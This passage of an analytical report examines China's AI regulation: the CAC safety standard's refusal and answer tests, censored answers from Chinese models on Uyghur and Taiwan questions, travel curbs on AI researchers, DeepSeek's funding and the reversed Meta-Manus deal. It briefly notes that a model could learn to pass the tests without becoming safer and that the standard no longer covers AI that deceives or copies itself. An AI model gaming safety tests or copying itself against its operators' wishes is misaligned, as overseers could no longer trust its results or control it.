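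The third test limits how far a company can protect itself by making its model refuse questions. It requires another 500 questions that the model should answer, on topics including China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs". A general-purpose chatbot therefore has to discuss the political system without producing anything on the banned list. The simplest way to do that is to repeat the official view, so the requirements encourage slanted answers as well as refusals.

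A specialised model is allowed to refuse more questions. The developer of a medical chatbot, for instance, can leave irrelevant topics out of the questions the model should answer, provided it adds them to the questions the model should refuse.

### How strict is the standard?

The numbers are exact, but the company draws its samples from questions it wrote itself. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. It doesn't expressly require the company to keep those questions out of the final assessment, so a model could learn to pass the test without becoming much more cautious in general. The CAC's own testing is the main safeguard against this.

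The standard is also formally voluntary, and a catalogue of Chinese standards lists it as "recommended". Under the 2024 document, a company must meet the pass rates to claim full compliance, while the sizes of the keyword list and question banks are only recommendations. However, the 2025 standard supports the filing process, and a company needs the CAC to accept its filing, so submitting far fewer than the recommended 10,000 keywords would be risky.

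The organisations that drafted the 2025 standard include the AI companies DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud and MiniMax, as well as a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. The AI law scholar Zhang Linghan is one of the individual drafters. CSET's introduction to its translation questions how far the state can enforce the stricter provisions, given the "cutthroat competition" in the industry and how quickly companies release new models. The provisions on copyright and personal data in training sets look especially hard to check. The political tests are easier to enforce because an official can ask the chatbot a question and read the answer.

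The 2025 standard also dropped the 2024 document's only passage about loss of control. That passage told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to pay attention to malware and to biological and chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. None of the 31 risks in the 2025 standard covers an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, so a model could pass every test in the standard and still be able to copy itself to another computer.

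### What approved models do with political questions

In 2025, Colville asked three Chinese models in English whether they could recommend any exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models were GLM-4.5 from Z.ai, Qwen3-235B-A22B from Alibaba and DeepSeek-R1-0528. The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in north-western China, and the sample test questions treat efforts to preserve their culture as a threat to national unity.

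GLM and DeepSeek named no programmes and both gave a stock answer about the government's work to preserve the traditional culture of all ethnic groups. Qwen recommended some programmes but also promoted government-sponsored ones, and advised appreciating Uyghur culture "within the boundary of maintaining national unity and social harmony". When asked about Taiwan's democratisation in a separate test, GLM denied that any such process existed.

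None of these answers was a plain refusal. They are what one would expect under a standard that requires models to discuss China's ethnic groups and also bans content that undermines national unity. Colville's test is good evidence of the form censorship takes, but a handful of answers can't show how common it is. Chatbots can answer the same question differently on different days, and he chose topics that were likely to cause trouble.

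Refusal rates are also easy to misread because they depend heavily on the questions asked. A model that only just met both of the standard's limits would refuse half of a set split evenly between forbidden and permitted questions. If only one question in ten were forbidden, the same model would refuse 14%. A count of refusals would also miss the answers about Uyghur culture, since the models did reply.

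### Hosted services and downloaded models

DeepSeek's own app has two layers of censorship. The first is in the model, which was trained on filtered data and then trained further on which answers to give. The second is in the service around the model, where software checks users' messages against keywords and staff watch for problems. Someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it at home gets only the first layer.

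The standard defines model-generated content as the original output, before any other processing, and applies the 90% pass rate to that output. A company can't rely on a filter that deletes bad answers before the user sees them, so it has to train the model itself to avoid bad answers. The effects of that training remain in the weights when somebody downloads them.

Colville's test offers some support for this. He reached DeepSeek's model through OpenRouter, an outside service that passes questions to companies hosting the model, and still got the official line. The answer therefore probably came from the model's training rather than a filter in DeepSeek's app. The evidence is limited, though, because OpenRouter can use many hosts and he didn't put the same question to the app and to a downloaded copy. A proper test would involve asking both the same questions many times.

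In a *Science* article summarised in *AI Safety in China #23*, Chinese legal and industry experts, including DeepSeek's Wu Shaoqing, explained that Chinese regulation focuses on service providers and exempts the open release of models. A foreign company that hosts a Chinese model therefore does not take on the Chinese duties to screen messages and suspend users. Anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to answer differently. The state has less control over a downloaded model than over a chatbot in China, but the model still reflects some of the state's preferences when it is downloaded.

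Models that run on phones are treated more like hosted services. The 2025 standard requires them to carry a keyword filter and keep safety logs on the device. The provider must update the keywords regularly when the phone is online.

### Does censorship hold Chinese AI back?

When Baidu launched Ernie Bot in March 2023, many observers expected censorship to hurt Chinese models. The launch went badly, with Baidu showing only recorded demonstrations and its chief executive, Robin Li, admitting that the model was "not perfect". Later tests by journalists and researchers confirmed the concerns about censorship, as Wenhao Ma recounts in ChinaFile's *Censorship Is Not Deterring Global Adoption of Chinese AI* (2026).

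Ma argues that the wider prediction was wrong, because DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have since built models that compete globally. That seems right, since most people use language models for tasks such as writing code, translating letters or summarising reports, where the 31 risks rarely come up. Ernie's early trouble is also poor evidence for the prediction, because the model had performance problems unrelated to politics.

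The reported talks on restricting overseas access to the best Chinese models also suggest there is foreign demand for those models, since officials would otherwise have little reason to discuss restrictions.

The claim that censorship would stop China from building competitive AI has failed, but censorship plausibly still loses Chinese companies some customers and takes effort to carry out. Adoption abroad doesn't rule this out, because low prices and downloadable weights may attract customers despite the censorship. Some buyers, such as newspapers and schools, have more reason than a software company to care about a model's account of Taiwan. Foreign users can also avoid part of the censorship by running the models themselves, while people in China use the fully censored version. Chinese companies also still pay for test questions, reviewers and monitoring staff.

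### Later rules

Since 2023 the government has added rules for specific problems. The national standard GB 45438-2025, in force since 1 September 2025, sets out how to label AI-generated content. It covers explicit labels, which people can see or hear, such as a line of text on an image, and implicit labels, which are stored in the file's data for software to find. Implicit labels help platforms identify synthetic material after users copy it from one site to another.

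On 10 April, the CAC and four other agencies issued the rules on human-like companion services that led ByteDance and Alibaba to withdraw custom personas in July 2026. The rules also bar providers from giving users' interaction data to third parties, according to GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office and four other departments* (2026), and require them to manage security from a service's launch to its closure. These services also go through filing, and the CAC counted one among those that completed it in September and October.

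China's legislature added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law on 28 October 2025, and the article took effect on 1 January 2026. Under Article 20, the state will support AI research, data and computing power, improve ethical rules, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety oversight. Concordia points out that the article belongs to a chapter on what the state will support and creates no new duties for developers. But it gives AI safety a place in national law, which ranks above the regulations that the CAC and other agencies write.

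In spring 2026, Concordia AI was unsure whether or when China would adopt a general AI law. Its *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) describes a proposal by scholars for such a law, which would require developers to monitor and prevent catastrophes caused by loss of control. In July, the NDRC, the state planner, called for faster work on the law, according to Merits & Tree. The NDRC's support makes a law more likely, but it does not commit the government to the scholars' version.

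## Reported state controls on DeepSeek and on AI staff

The filing rules are published and apply to every company with a public chatbot. Since early 2025, journalists have also reported controls on particular companies and people, starting with DeepSeek. Most of these claims come from unnamed sources who spoke to The Information, Bloomberg or The Wall Street Journal, and many other outlets have repeated them.

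### DeepSeek after R1

In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem before answering. It performed nearly as well as the best American models and seemed to have needed much less computing power. Liang Wenfeng soon began receiving invitations to meet China's leaders, and local governments started using DeepSeek's models, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*.

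In March 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek's executives had restricted foreign travel for some of the staff who develop its models. It cited three people familiar with the company, which is fairly good evidence that the restriction existed. The Decoder, citing insiders, said that employees working on the models had to surrender their passports. It put DeepSeek's entire staff at about 130, so the restriction cannot have covered many people.

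It is unclear whether the company or the state ordered the restriction. The Information's sources attributed it to executives, and a company has its own reason to keep researchers at home, since competitors would like to hire them. But officials could have told the executives to do it, and the engineers who handed over their passports might not have known.

A Wall Street Journal report from the same month makes state involvement more plausible. According to The Decoder's summary, the authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers not to visit the United States and its allies unless absolutely necessary. Officials feared that the travellers might leak sensitive information, that American companies might buy valuable technology, or that a foreign government might detain executives as diplomatic leverage. The warning was not a ban, so DeepSeek's managers had either gone further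 than it advised or received separate instructions.

Two different people told The Information that the government of Zhejiang, DeepSeek's home province, had begun requiring potential investors to pass a screening before they could meet DeepSeek's leaders in person.

The evidence for the screening is weaker than for the travel limits because it comes from two anonymous sources rather than three. Neither the criteria nor the name of any rejected investor has become public. The screening put the provincial government between DeepSeek and potential investors, but it may also have been partly a service to the company. DeepSeek had suddenly become famous and had no outside shareholders at the time, so its managers may have welcomed help turning investors away.

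### Travel approval at other companies

On 26 May 2026, Bloomberg reported that government agencies had begun requiring some AI professionals at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before travelling abroad. ThePrint's *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent* (2026) carries the full article. Unlike the March 2025 report, Bloomberg's clearly attributes the restriction to the state.

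The people affected include startup founders, researchers and executives. According to Bloomberg's sources, the authorities choose them by their assessed importance to the country, rather than just by seniority or employer. A young researcher with rare knowledge of how to train large models could therefore need approval even if a vice-president in charge of advertising does not.

Some engineers at private companies had been reporting their travel plans to the authorities for some time, but they did not necessarily need permission to go. Under the newer arrangement, they need approval before they travel.

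Bloomberg couldn't establish how many people the curbs covered or which roles the authorities might add. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the industry ministry did not respond to its requests for comment. *China Restricts Overseas Travel for Top AI Talent at Alibaba and DeepSeek* (Ghosh, 2026) noted at the time that Reuters could not immediately verify the story. Bloomberg's report is detailed and comes from more than one person, but the many articles that followed it do not independently confirm it.

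Some of those articles also changed it. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* says Bloomberg reported a pattern of top researchers handing their passports to their employers. The text that ThePrint carries describes employers holding passports only at state-owned enterprises, and says private-sector staff need approval. The Next Web also dates the DeepSeek restrictions to 2026, a year too late. Its claim about passports at other private companies therefore needs better support.

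The line between company policy and government guidance may nonetheless be blurred. According to The Next Web, employers justify the arrangement by telling staff that they may have access to state or commercial secrets, a reason that covers both the government's interest and the company's.

### Spouses and children

Bloomberg reported on 28 September 2026 that the controls had been extended further, to the families of some executives in AI and chipmaking whose work the authorities consider critical to national security. These executives now needed approval for their spouses and children to travel abroad, even for short trips. The Taiwanese journalist 黃 (2026) summarises the report in *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令 嚴防AI技術外流* and stresses that the measures were not a blanket ban on travel and that it was unclear whether they covered the families of everyone on the list.

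According to the Ukrainian news site Internetua, two of Bloomberg's sources said that agencies had already told several specialists about the requirement for relatives. The authorities planned to add more people over time. This is reasonable evidence that some families need permission, but not that every AI engineer's family does.

吳 notes that older restrictions on university researchers, nuclear scientists and managers of state companies sometimes extended to their families too. Applying such rules to the relatives of people who work for private technology companies is new.

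### How approval works

Nobody has published the procedure for approving travel by AI staff. The reports say only that staff need permission from the "relevant authorities". They don't say which office decides, how long a decision takes or whether a person can appeal. They also don't describe any refusals, so readers can't tell whether approval is a formality for most trips.

The closest model is the system for officials and managers of state-owned enterprises, whose employers are known to hold the passports of senior executives and Party officials. A manager who wants to holiday in Japan asks the employer for permission, collects the passport if the employer agrees, and returns it after the trip.

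Requiring staff to hand in their passports is legally different from an exit ban. Song and Guan (2026), lawyers at Han Kun, explain that an official who travels without the employer's approval, or fails to return a passport, has generally broken an internal rule. Border officers can stop someone only after a government authority has formally imposed a restriction and notified the immigration service. In practice, the difference is small for anyone whose employer holds their passport. The Next Web calls the passport requirement an informal exit ban without judicial review.

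The State Council's September 2026 rules on leaving and entering the country only partly support 吳's reading that they are the legal basis for the later tightening. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets MOFCOM and other State Council departments bar citizens from leaving if they violate "export control, technology import-export administration, or other regulations" in a way that may endanger industrial or technological security.

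Song and Guan conclude that the authorities cannot use this provision against someone solely because of their occupation or employer. An engineer who gave controlled technology to a foreign company could face a ban, but working at DeepSeek would not be enough. They also find that the rules create no new system of exit approval. In *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定*, the Japanese trade-security organisation CISTEC (2026) reads Article 4 more broadly, as a clear basis for bans on national security grounds even where nobody has broken a specific law such as the export control rules. The wording supports Song and Guan's reading more, although "other regulations" gives the authorities some discretion.

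Officials may not need the new rules to restrict travel abroad. China's exit and entry law, in force since 2013, already lets State Council departments stop citizens from leaving if they may endanger national security or interests. Song and Guan identify this clause, Article 12(5), as the existing basis for exit restrictions. The clause could justify a ban on a particular researcher, but it does not set up a list of people who must ask permission before every trip. Article 4 of the new rules does not mention relatives. The legal basis for the reported approval system therefore remains unknown.

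Under the new rules, the authority that imposes a formal ban must give the person written notice of the facts, the reasons, the legal basis and the ways to challenge it. Article 6 lets the authority skip this notice if telling the person might affect national security or a criminal investigation. The rules don't limit how long a ban for breaching technology controls can last, though they limit bans for some other offences to between six months and three years.

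Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore told the news agency AFP that such grounds "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted", and that outsiders will learn how China uses the powers only from actual cases (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, The New Indian Express, 2026).

The rules also give companies their own reason to restrict travel. Song and Guan advise companies to check before a trip what technical information an employee might share, and to keep written records. They say AI researchers need particular attention, and warn that even a conversation might count as a transfer of controlled technology. A cautious company could follow this advice without official instruction, which makes it still harder to tell company policy from state orders.

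Separate outbound investment rules, in force since 1 July 2026, restrict companies from sending technical staff abroad in some circumstances, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

### Pressure over chips

DeepSeek's choice of chips matters to the government because China wants to depend less on American technology. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that, after DeepSeek released R1, the authorities encouraged it to use Huawei's Ascend processors instead of chips from the American company Nvidia. According to the newspaper's unnamed sources, DeepSeek tried to train its next model on the Huawei chips, ran into persistent technical problems and went back to Nvidia for training. It still planned to use Huawei's chips to run the finished model.

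The story comes from one newspaper, and "encouraged" is much weaker than "ordered". If the story is accurate, it also shows the pressure had limits, because DeepSeek could return to Nvidia when the Chinese chips did not work well enough.

Some later evidence suggests that DeepSeek continued to depend on Nvidia's chips. In July 2026, a purported transcript of a meeting between Liang and unidentified people spread online. Chinese media reported that he had spoken about relying on Nvidia's chips and about China's persistent lag behind the United States in AI. Bloomberg had not verified the posts, and DeepSeek had not immediately responded to questions, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Fortune (2026). Even if the transcript were genuine, it would not be evidence of what officials had told DeepSeek to buy.

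### Money from Tencent and CATL

The evidence on DeepSeek's funding is much better than the evidence on its chips or its employees' passports, because listed companies have to disclose some investments. After DeepSeek's first funding round in June 2026, a subsidiary of the luggage maker Anhui Korrun had an indirect stake in the company. Korrun confirmed in a regulatory filing that the round raised about 50 billion yuan, and put DeepSeek's value at more than 350 billion yuan, according to Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026).

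The amounts from individual investors come from press reports. This is the breakdown in TMTPost's *DeepSeek Completes Record $7.4 Billion First External Funding Round* (2026):

| Investor in the June round | Reported amount (billion yuan) |
|---|---|
| Liang Wenfeng, the founder | 20 |
| Tencent, the maker of WeChat | 10 |
| CATL, the battery manufacturer | 5 |
| JD.com, an online retailer | 3 |
| NetEase, a games company | 3 |
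| IDG Capital, an investment firm | 3 |
| National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund | 1 |

The state AI fund had originally planned to lead the round, according to TechCentral.ie, but supplied only about 2% of the money. It got better terms than the other outside investors, buying its stake directly, with voting rights and without their five-year ban on selling. According to Emirates 24/7's *China's AI startup DeepSeek closes over $7b funding with unusual deal structure*, these terms come from a report by The Information that Reuters could not immediately verify.

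At Korrun's valuation, one billion yuan would buy less than 0.3% of the company, a stake too small to decide a vote. The fund's stake would matter more if it came with a special right, such as a veto over a sale, but the reported terms do not include one.

DeepSeek began talks on a second round within weeks. The company had paused them by late July, when the posts about Liang's meeting were circulating. Fortune reports no official intervention after the founder's embarrassing remarks and describes the negotiations as still fluid.

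The talks resumed, and on 22 October the state-run China Daily reported that DeepSeek was nearing a $15 billion funding round backed by Tencent and CATL (Zhang, 2026). Tencent and CATL are commercial companies, so their investment is not in itself a state control, though the state also has influence over them.

The list of backers is consistent with the screening that The Information described in 2025, since officials would be most likely to approve large Chinese companies as investors. It doesn't prove that the screening continued. DeepSeek might have picked the same investors without any official involvement, because Tencent can offer customers and both companies could invest very large sums.

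### Why restrict travel?

The reported fear of detention abroad best explains the 2025 warnings, which concerned the United States and its allies. The fear has a well-known precedent in Canada's 2018 arrest of Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's finance chief, at the request of the United States. She spent almost three years in Canada. But the 2026 reports describe approval for overseas travel in general. A researcher going to a conference in a country friendly to China runs little risk of arrest, so unless officials readily approve such trips, detention is probably not their only concern.

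A wish to keep technical secrets from leaking could explain why, according to Bloomberg's sources, the authorities choose people more for what they know than for their rank. DeepSeek does publish its models, and a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV said in October 2026 that the company had obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights", according to Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*. But someone who downloads a model doesn't get the failed experiments, the tricks that made training work or the plans for the next version, much of which an experienced researcher remembers.

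The curbs on families point more towards a fear that people will leave for good. An executive's spouse probably knows few secrets about training AI models, but an executive whose spouse and children are in China has a strong reason to come home. According to 吳, officials worry that information could leak through relatives, while outside observers suspect that the authorities want to stop whole families from fleeing. The restrictions could also reflect a fear that relatives would be detained as leverage.

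China had recently lost both people and technology when Manus, an AI startup, moved to Singapore and was then bought by Meta. The authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving China while investigating the deal. Bloomberg's sources said in May that the plan to restrict AI staff was not necessarily linked to Manus. 黃 likewise reports no evidence that the case directly triggered the later curbs on families.

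Poaching and leaks are hard to separate, because a researcher who joins an American laboratory takes both skills and knowledge, and the officials may not distinguish between them. A record of which trips they refuse would help explain the restrictions. If they blocked visits to the United States but allowed most others, concern about detention would look more important. If they let people attend conferences but not take their families, emigration would be the better explanation.

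There is less evidence that the travel restrictions are meant to punish critics or ensure loyalty to the Party. In the reports, officials select people for their strategic importance, and no source describes a researcher who lost the right to travel because of political opinions. The restrictions could still serve that purpose later, because an engineer who needs permission for each family holiday has a good reason not to annoy the officials who grant it.

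The curbs could also lose China some of its next generation of researchers, even if they keep today's leading ones in the country. Bloomberg notes that the curbs may force ambitious engineers to choose early in their careers between staying in China and going abroad. A student who expects to need permission to travel after becoming successful might decide to leave before then.

The officials in these accounts worry about foreign companies and governments getting hold of Chinese technology. None of the reported motives concerns AI escaping human control.

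### Claims without public evidence

The reports on travel, investors, chips and funding do not show that the state runs DeepSeek, though people sometimes describe it that way. None of them describes officials working inside the company, approving its experiments or routinely monitoring its research. Cheng and Lim found that the state has board seats at some other Chinese AI companies, but in the reported funding terms, the state's only formal power over DeepSeek is the AI fund's small vote.

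This lack of evidence does not show that no such controls exist. A company would have little reason to announce that an official was reading its research plans, and employees who need permission to travel would take a risk by telling a journalist about it.

In September 2026 the CAC was reportedly investigating whether DeepSeek and Moonshot AI had sent their users' prompts to Claude, a model made by the American company Anthropic. That investigation is about how the companies handle users' data, and it doesn't show that the CAC supervises what DeepSeek's researchers work on.

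## Takeovers, foreign money and companies that move abroad

Travel restrictions keep individual researchers in China, but a company can still leave by moving its headquarters abroad or selling itself to a foreign buyer. In April 2026 China ordered Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to undo its purchase of Manus, an AI agent company whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes this as the first publicly confirmed use of China's foreign investment security review to undo a cross-border AI deal.

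### How Manus left China

Chambers' *Offshore Shell, Onshore Roots*, an analysis by a Chinese disputes lawyer, gives a timeline of the company. The founder, Xiao Hong, started an earlier software business in Wuhan around 2015. Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology followed in April 2022, and its engineers built the early version of Manus. An offshore company, Butterfly Effect Pte. Ltd., appeared in Singapore around 2023, well before the founders had a product to sell.

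Manus opened to invited users in March 2025. It could browse websites and write a report without step-by-step instructions, splitting the work among several language models. Within about two months, the company behind it raised $75 million in a round led by Benchmark, an American venture capital firm, and a Benchmark partner joined its board.

In mid-2025 Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore. It reportedly took most of its China-based employees with it and laid off others. By December it had 105 employees in Singapore, Tokyo and San Francisco, and said its annual recurring revenue had passed $100 million.

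On 29 December Manus announced that it was joining Meta. The companies never published a price, but Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026) put it at around $2 billion, and other press estimates reached $2.5 billion. Meta soon began building Manus's technology into its chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* by the online education company DeepLearning.AI.

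### The review and the order

On 8 January 2026 a MOFCOM spokesperson said the ministry and other departments would assess whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfer, data, outbound investment and cross-border mergers. The NDRC, the state planner, opened a security review the same month.

In March The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had interviewed two Manus executives, under the headline "Manus's Leaders Can't Leave China". Many accounts describe an exit ban, but according to Chambers, the article itself said the executives had been advised to stay in the country for the time being, not formally banned from leaving. MOFCOM said on 2 April that it was not aware of the situation. The evidence therefore supports the claim that officials put pressure on the two men, but not that they issued a legal order.

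China announced the decision on 27 April in a single sentence. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) reports that the NDRC office in charge of foreign investment reviews had prohibited the acquisition and ordered the parties to revoke it. Headlines said China had "blocked" the deal, although Meta had completed it four months earlier.

### Beijing's claim over a Singapore company

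China's review rules, in force since 2021, normally apply when a foreign investor buys into a Chinese business, but in this case an American company had bought a Singaporean one. The published decision does not explain why the rules applied, so lawyers have had to infer the reasoning.

Chambers first cites Article 2 of the Foreign Investment Law, which covers foreigners' investment in China, whether made "directly or indirectly". The review rules cover deals in which a foreign investor gains "actual control" of a business in fields such as important information technology or key technologies. The decision referred to the "Manus project" rather than to shares in a particular company. Chambers infers that the regulators treated the early work in Beijing, the move to Singapore and the sale to Meta as one continuous transaction.

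Commentators close to the state gave a similar account. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* collects their statements, including a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account run by the state broadcaster CCTV. The commentators call the method "look-through review", meaning that regulators look past where a company is registered to where its technology, staff and data came from. A lawyer who spoke to CCTV said that Manus had moved its core business out of China piece by piece until little was left in the Chinese company.

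This is a broad claim of power, since Manus reported having no employees in China when Meta bought it. Its limits are unclear, because nobody has said how much of the work must be done in China for a project to count as Chinese, or whether the connection weakens over time. A company that wrote its first version in Beijing and then spent five years rebuilding it in Singapore could not tell from the decision whether it needs permission to sell itself.

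The two sides also disagree about whether the companies broke the rules. Shen Ziying, a Chinese lawyer with long experience of these reviews, told Yuyuan Tantian that Meta and Manus should have filed for review before the deal, but neither did. Associated Press' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) reports that Meta maintained the deal complied fully with the law.

The authorities have made no public finding under the other laws that MOFCOM listed in January. The case under the technology export rules looks uncertain. Chambers notes that the relevant entry in the export catalogue covered AI interfaces only if they were designed specifically for Chinese or minority languages.

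Meta and Manus had no right of appeal. Article 35 of the Foreign Investment Law makes a lawful security review decision final, which rules out both a lawsuit and an administrative challenge. Companies have to bargain before the decision, and the rules let them consult officials before filing, change the deal during the review or accept conditions. Chambers thinks the order probably followed a failed negotiation. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under MOFCOM, said on CCTV that regulators had consulted the parties, but his tie to the ministry means he isn't a neutral source.

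The United States has used comparable powers against a Chinese owner. In 2020 it ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, after an investment review of an acquisition made in 2017. But the American government published its reasons, whereas China published only the outcome in the Manus case. ByteDance could also challenge a later American law in court, though it lost.

### Technology, talent and data

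The official side has since given some reasons through the media. Shen said a deal like this one risks foreign control of core algorithms, the loss of a research team that did its main work in China, and foreign access to sensitive Chinese data. Zhou said that if Manus had succeeded, more start-ups might have copied it by developing their technology in China, moving their ownership abroad and selling themselves to an American company.

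Zhu, a policy researcher at Zhejiang University, defended the order in an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN (Zhu 2026). Zhu points out that agents can log into accounts, run code and operate across platforms by themselves, but is concerned about who would own the technology and see the data, rather than about agents acting against their users' wishes. The other official and semi-official explanations are also about foreign control of Manus, and do not mention losing control of AI.

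China probably also wanted to protect its domestic industry. Chambers argues that Chinese start-ups benefit from cheap engineering talent, electricity and infrastructure at home, and that China loses the successful ones if American companies buy them. That motive would explain the intervention better than a fear about Manus's data alone, because conditions on a sale can often solve a data problem.

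### What happened after the order

A completed merger is hard to undo, especially when the buyer has already combined the two companies' software. By June, Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, according to *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (Lee, 2026).

On 11 August Manus told users it would delete data that "certain users" had generated since 29 December, the day Meta acquired the company. Users had until 23 August to back up their data. *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026) reports that Manus attributed the deletion to regulatory requirements in "specific parts of the world", which it did not name.

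By early September Manus was operating independently again under its original founders, as TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026) reports. In October its parent company announced a funding round of more than $500 million (S$639 million), led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital. Existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026).

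Deutscher (2026), in *AI agent developer Manus raises $500M+ at reported $4B valuation*, gives a valuation twice Caixin's estimate of Meta's price. If that is right, the founders own part of a company worth more than the one they sold. But their stake is not cash, and they have lost the chance to take Meta's money and leave.

Manus may also have moved partly back to China. 可杨 (2026), in *Manus完成新一轮融资 博裕投资、IDG资本领投*, reports that its parent, Beijing Butterfly Effect Technology, the company where Manus began, announced the funding round. However, one line in a news report is not enough to establish who now owns the Singapore business. Manus still sells abroad and had recently released version 2.0 to overseas users.

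### The June 2026 rules on overseas deals

The review applied to Manus covers foreign investment in China. On 1 June 2026 the State Council published separate regulations, effective 1 July, on money, technology and business assets leaving China. In an explanation carried by Xinhua, officials from the justice ministry, the NDRC and MOFCOM said that rising geopolitical risk had made the older ministry-level rules inadequate, and that the new regulations would protect Chinese investors abroad.

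The regulations apply to investors in China, including companies, other organisations and, for the first time at this level, individual residents, according to Charltons' *China's 2026 Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). They also cover a foreign company's Chinese subsidiary. "Investment" covers any contribution of assets, shares, loans or guarantees that brings ownership, control or similar rights in a business abroad, even indirectly. The same approach applies to investments in Hong Kong, through which many Chinese companies hold their foreign businesses.

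The older approval system continues underneath the new rules:

| Situation | What the investor must do | Who handles it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive project abroad | Get approval | NDRC and MOFCOM |
| Other investment abroad | File the details | NDRC and MOFCOM |
| Sending capital abroad | Register the transfer | Banks, supervised by the foreign exchange regulator |
| Investment or later sale that may affect national security | Cooperate with a security review and obey the decision | NDRC and MOFCOM, with other departments |
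| Use of technology on the restricted export list | Get an export permit | MOFCOM |

Haynes Boone's *China's First Overarching Outbound Investment Regulation* confirms that the NDRC and MOFCOM jointly lead the security review. Article 15 of the regulation extends the review to the "transfer or disposal" of assets connected with an investment. (The quotation is from Xinhua's English text, *Regulations of the State Council on Foreign Investment*, where "Foreign" should be "Outbound".) The authorities can therefore stop a Chinese company from setting up a business abroad, or from selling one it set up years earlier.

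Article 13 prohibits investors from getting around an export ban by sending engineers abroad, giving technical guidance from China or training foreign staff. For technology that China restricts but does not ban, the investor needs a permit first. The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia points out that this creates no new export permit. It mainly stops companies from avoiding export controls by presenting a technology transfer as an investment.

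Suppose a Beijing start-up puts its software and some of its engineers into a new Singapore company in return for shares. The start-up must file the investment or get approval, and it needs a permit if the software is on the restricted list. If an American company later offers to buy the Singapore business, the start-up's sale of its shares can trigger a security review. Under these rules the Chinese government could act against the Chinese seller, so it would no longer need to argue that the American purchase was indirect investment in China.

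The fines are modest. A company that ignores an order to end a prohibited investment pays between 0.5% and 1% of the amount invested, which is at most $500,000 on a $50 million project. The managers responsible pay up to 100,000 yuan each. The power to make a company dispose of its shares matters far more, and so does a possible ban on investing abroad for one to three years.

It is hard to predict how often officials will intervene. Mayer Brown (2026) noted in June that the scope, procedure and thresholds of the security review still depended on detailed rules that had not yet been issued. Until they are, a cautious company has reason to ask permission for almost any overseas deal that involves AI.

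### Other start-ups and American money

In July Reuters reported that China had opened inquiries during 2026 into whether Manus and other AI start-ups that had moved abroad had broken export control laws. The story, as carried by The Straits Times, cited three people. It did not name the other start-ups or report any outcome.

The state has also reportedly tried to influence who invests in companies that stay. According to The Next Web, the NDRC and other agencies told ByteDance, Moonshot AI, StepFun and other major developers in late April to turn down American investment in their next funding rounds unless they had clearance. This would go well beyond what happened in 2025, when one provincial government screened DeepSeek's potential investors.

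"We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment," NDRC spokesman Li Chao said, as quoted by Deng in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. Li denied a general ban on foreign money, but not the requirement described in the report, that companies ask before accepting American money.

More formal limits on who can fund domestic AI start-ups may follow. Officials raised the possibility at MOFCOM-led meetings with technology companies in the summer of 2026, but only one of Reuters' sources mentioned this, and officials had apparently not settled on a proposal.

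Since January 2025 the United States has also restricted its own citizens and companies from investing in Chinese AI, though its concerns differ from China's. Geopolitechs suggests that the restrictions help explain why Washington has been silent about the Manus order, since some American security officials had disliked the deal too.

### State money, shares and Party organisations

The state can also make staying in China attractive, for instance by investing in companies directly. In 2026, the national AI fund and state-owned companies put money into DeepSeek. A company that can raise billions of yuan at home needs American investors less.

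Local governments help in less visible ways. DeepSeek and its parent, High-Flyer, belong to a heavily subsidised innovation corridor in Hangzhou, according to the Jamestown Foundation. A High-Flyer company received national "high-tech enterprise" status in 2020 and 2023, which normally lowers a company's corporate tax rate. In 2023 DeepSeek's Beijing arm was one of 30 main drafters of a national plan for data security standards, so official recognition can bring both money and influence over rules. None of this shows how much public money DeepSeek received, or that its models depended on it.

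A state investor can also take a very small stake that carries special rights, often called a "golden share". According to Chinese company records, a state-backed investor bought 1% of ByteDance's main domestic subsidiary in 2021 and got one of its three board seats. That subsidiary was important for ByteDance's news and video apps, and the purchase came two years before ByteDance released its Doubao chatbot. The deal is therefore good evidence that the state has influence over a company that makes AI, but only weak evidence that this influence extends to the AI itself.

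Party organisations are more common than golden shares. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and Chinese company law requires the company to support that organisation's activities. A Party committee can pass on official priorities and tell the authorities what is happening inside the firm. However, the accounts of DeepSeek's funding and the Manus sale do not describe a Party committee taking part in either, and the existence of a committee is weak evidence of who decides what a laboratory builds.

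### Will founders stay or leave earlier?

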